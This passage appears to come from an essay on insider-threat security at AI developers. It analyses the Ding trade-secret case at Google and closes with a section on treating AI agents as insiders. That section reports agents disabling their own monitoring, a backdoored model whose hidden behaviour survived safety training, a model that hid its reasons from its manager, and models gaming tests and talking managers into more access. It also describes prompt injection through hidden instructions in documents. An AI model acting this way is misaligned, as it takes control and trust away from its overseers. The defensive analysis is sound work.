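Google described Ding as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). An assessor who started with job titles might have overlooked him, but NPSA's method would have started with what he could access. Google had restricted its most sensitive files to staff whose work related to them. Ding's work did, so the question was whether he needed access to all of them.

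The company also had the kind of combined record that NPSA recommends. It collected door records, login locations and other data in one database, and software and analysts looked for mismatches, such as an employee who entered an American office while logging in from abroad. The case supports NPSA's warning about shared passes, because a colleague with Ding's pass could undermine these checks. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, the colleague scanned it on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this favour.

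Google had its best chance to discover the full extent of Ding's uploads on 8 December, when an investigator questioned him. The company had noticed that he had uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in China. Only then did it search his network history and find the 500 older files.

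That was 19 months after the first upload. The logs recorded what he had done, but nobody had used them to stop him, a weakness CPNI also found in many of its own cases. Following NPSA's exit advice wouldn't have uncovered the earlier uploads, because a review of the 30 days before his resignation would have reached back only to 26 November and found only the December files. For staff who can open its most valuable files, a developer should look back over at least a year.

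The critical pathway explains little here. Neither the indictment nor the verdict announcement describes resentment, debt or a personal crisis, though prosecutors did not need to mention them. Ding seems to have wanted to run a company. A sympathetic manager might have learned of his ambition but probably would not have found out about the copying.

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went unnoticed for a year and a half at one of the world's best-resourced technology companies. Someone trained by an intelligence service would presumably do better. The copying took place in 2022 and 2023, so the case is not a guide to Google's security today. Level 3 of RAND's newer scheme includes controls on copying and pasting, which address Ding's method directly.

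### Fit and misfit

NPSA's impact-first approach to risk suits an asset that can be copied, as the invented AI company in Bristol found. Prevention also matters more to an AI developer than to most employers, because the developer may recover nothing by catching a thief after a copy has been uploaded, whereas a supermarket that catches a thief can recover its stock.

Research culture is harder to reconcile with the advice. AI researchers publish papers, talk at conferences and move between companies, and new ideas often come from combining several projects. Compartments limit what one insider can take, but they also stop honest colleagues from helping one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend an informal need-to-know rule at level 2 and formal compartments only from level 3. A developer could reserve formal compartments for a few results that would save a competitor a year, and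 leave the rest of its research fairly open.

Many researchers in Britain come from abroad. A ban on hiring Chinese nationals would have kept out Ding, who is one, but it would also have kept out many honest people, and in Britain it would almost always be unlawful. The two companies he hid were a much better warning sign than his nationality.

A developer can't rely on security clearances, because it can get them only for staff whose work involves protected government assets. RAND's level 5 requires cleared staff or an equivalent check, so a British company could not reach it without the government's help. Level 4 is also difficult, because its reports on relationships and limits on private travel intrude on people's lives, and an employer would have to show under data protection law that each one was necessary and proportionate.

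A company with offices in London and California also has to run one programme under two legal systems. Its security team in California may want the London staff's logs in the same database as everyone else's, but the London office has to meet the ICO's requirements before it sends them.

Staff who worry about safety are the hardest group for an insider programme to handle. Suppose a researcher in London believes that her company is about to release a model in breach of its own safety framework. A voluntary framework is not in itself a legal obligation, so whistleblowing law would probably protect her only if she reasonably believed that the model was likely to endanger people. That is harder to show when the danger is novel. She would also look much like an insider threat, since she would be collecting internal documents and might be angry with her managers. RAND puts whistleblower protection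 at level 2 and an insider threat programme at level 3. This order is sensible because employees need a safe way to speak up before the company starts looking for unusual behaviour.

### What to take from each country

A British developer should build its programme on NPSA's role-based assessment and keep the UK practice of treating most warning signs as a reason to offer help. Following the ICO's rules is a legal duty, but it is also useful because the company has to decide what it is looking for before it collects the data.

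An AI developer should follow the American government's programmes in giving a senior official written authority to get records from every department. On 8 December, Google's investigators needed Ding's travel, outside jobs and upload history together, but they apparently had only part of this. The developer should also adopt the American exception for whistleblowers and extend it to good-faith reports that the company has broken its own safety framework.

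The company can use RAND's levels to decide how strict its security should be. Level 3 is a reasonable minimum for weights that a competitor would steal, because it is the first level that covers disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The company can also start on parts of level 4, such as requiring a second person to approve any access to the most sensitive material, without restricting employees' holidays.

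### Can an AI system be an insider?

NPSA defines an insider as a person, so an AI agent that reads a company's files and runs its code is not one. Martin and Mercer propose replacing "person" with "entity" in Martin's definition, which depends on the betrayal of trust. The same change would work less well in NPSA's definition, which covers anyone with authorised access. A backup program also has authorised access, so it would count as an insider, which few employers would want. NPSA would need to exclude systems that cannot choose their own actions.

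The idea has moved quickly from theory to practice. In 2025 Martin and Mercer could point to only a few cases, most of them experiments, and noted that nobody was looking for more. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The same month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under somebody else's control. He wanted an authorised person to be able to stop it mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. Microsoft sells both AI agents and tools for controlling them, so he has a commercial interest, but his advice has the advantage that companies can follow it without first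 deciding what a model intends.

Martin and Mercer compare humans and AI systems on several characteristics, and the comparison holds best for access. An agent can accumulate permissions as staff connect it to more systems, much as a long-serving employee does. It may also persuade a manager to grant more by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise. The Bristol company could add "testing agent" to its register as a role, list what the agent can reach and remove any access it doesn't need.

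**External influence** also applies well to AI agents. Just as a hostile state can recruit an engineer, an attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent will read. This attack may be much easier than recruiting a person because it takes no friendship, money or blackmail. It can also affect every copy of the agent that reads the document.

That last difference weakens one of the best controls in personnel security, the rule that two people must approve a risky action. If each reviewer misses one harmful change in ten, two people who make mistakes independently would both miss only one in 100. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same changes, which would leave the rate close to one in ten. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different suppliers check each other, which should help, although models trained on similar data may still miss some of the same changes.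 A human reviewer is safer for an action as important as copying the weights.

On **timing**, a model can arrive with a harmful tendency, like an infiltrator, or acquire one later. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave maliciously in secret, and later safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model can also change after new data, altered instructions or tampering. CPNI's figure for infiltrators describes people, so it can't be used to estimate how often models arrive with harmful tendencies or acquire them later. Testing a model again whenever its supplier updates it is a good equivalent of the advice to screen staff again when they change jobs.

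**Covertness** is easier for a model than for a human insider in some ways and harder in others. A model may have read about every published insider case, and it works faster than any person watching it. But a company can put a model through the same test 10,000 times, which no employee would tolerate, and record everything it does. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating such tests, so a test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than it seems.

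Intentionality is the weakest part of the comparison. In one experiment that Martin and Mercer describe, a model acted on an illegal share tip and hid its real reasons from its manager. They think this can be explained without assuming that the model meant to deceive as a person would. Whether it meant to may not matter much for NPSA's purposes, because an insider event can be intentional or unintentional, but it matters more for the response. A talk about workload might calm a resentful engineer, but a model has no career, family or debts that would explain what it did, so the company has to change the model's instructions, training or access instead.

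Deterrence has no clear equivalent either. Nobody can imprison a model, and the National Security Act applies to persons. Martin and Mercer note there is no agreement on who should be accountable when an AI system causes harm. An employer can settle this internally by naming a member of staff who is accountable for each agent, approves its access and can switch it off.

Monitoring an agent is easier than monitoring an employee. The ICO's limits protect workers, so a company may record everything an agent does without weighing the agent's privacy. But the logs will also contain what employees asked the agent to do, and the usual rules apply to those requests. Switching an agent off is simpler than dismissing someone, but the company still needs a leavers' checklist, because the agent may have saved passwords, scheduled tasks or created accounts that keep working after it has stopped.
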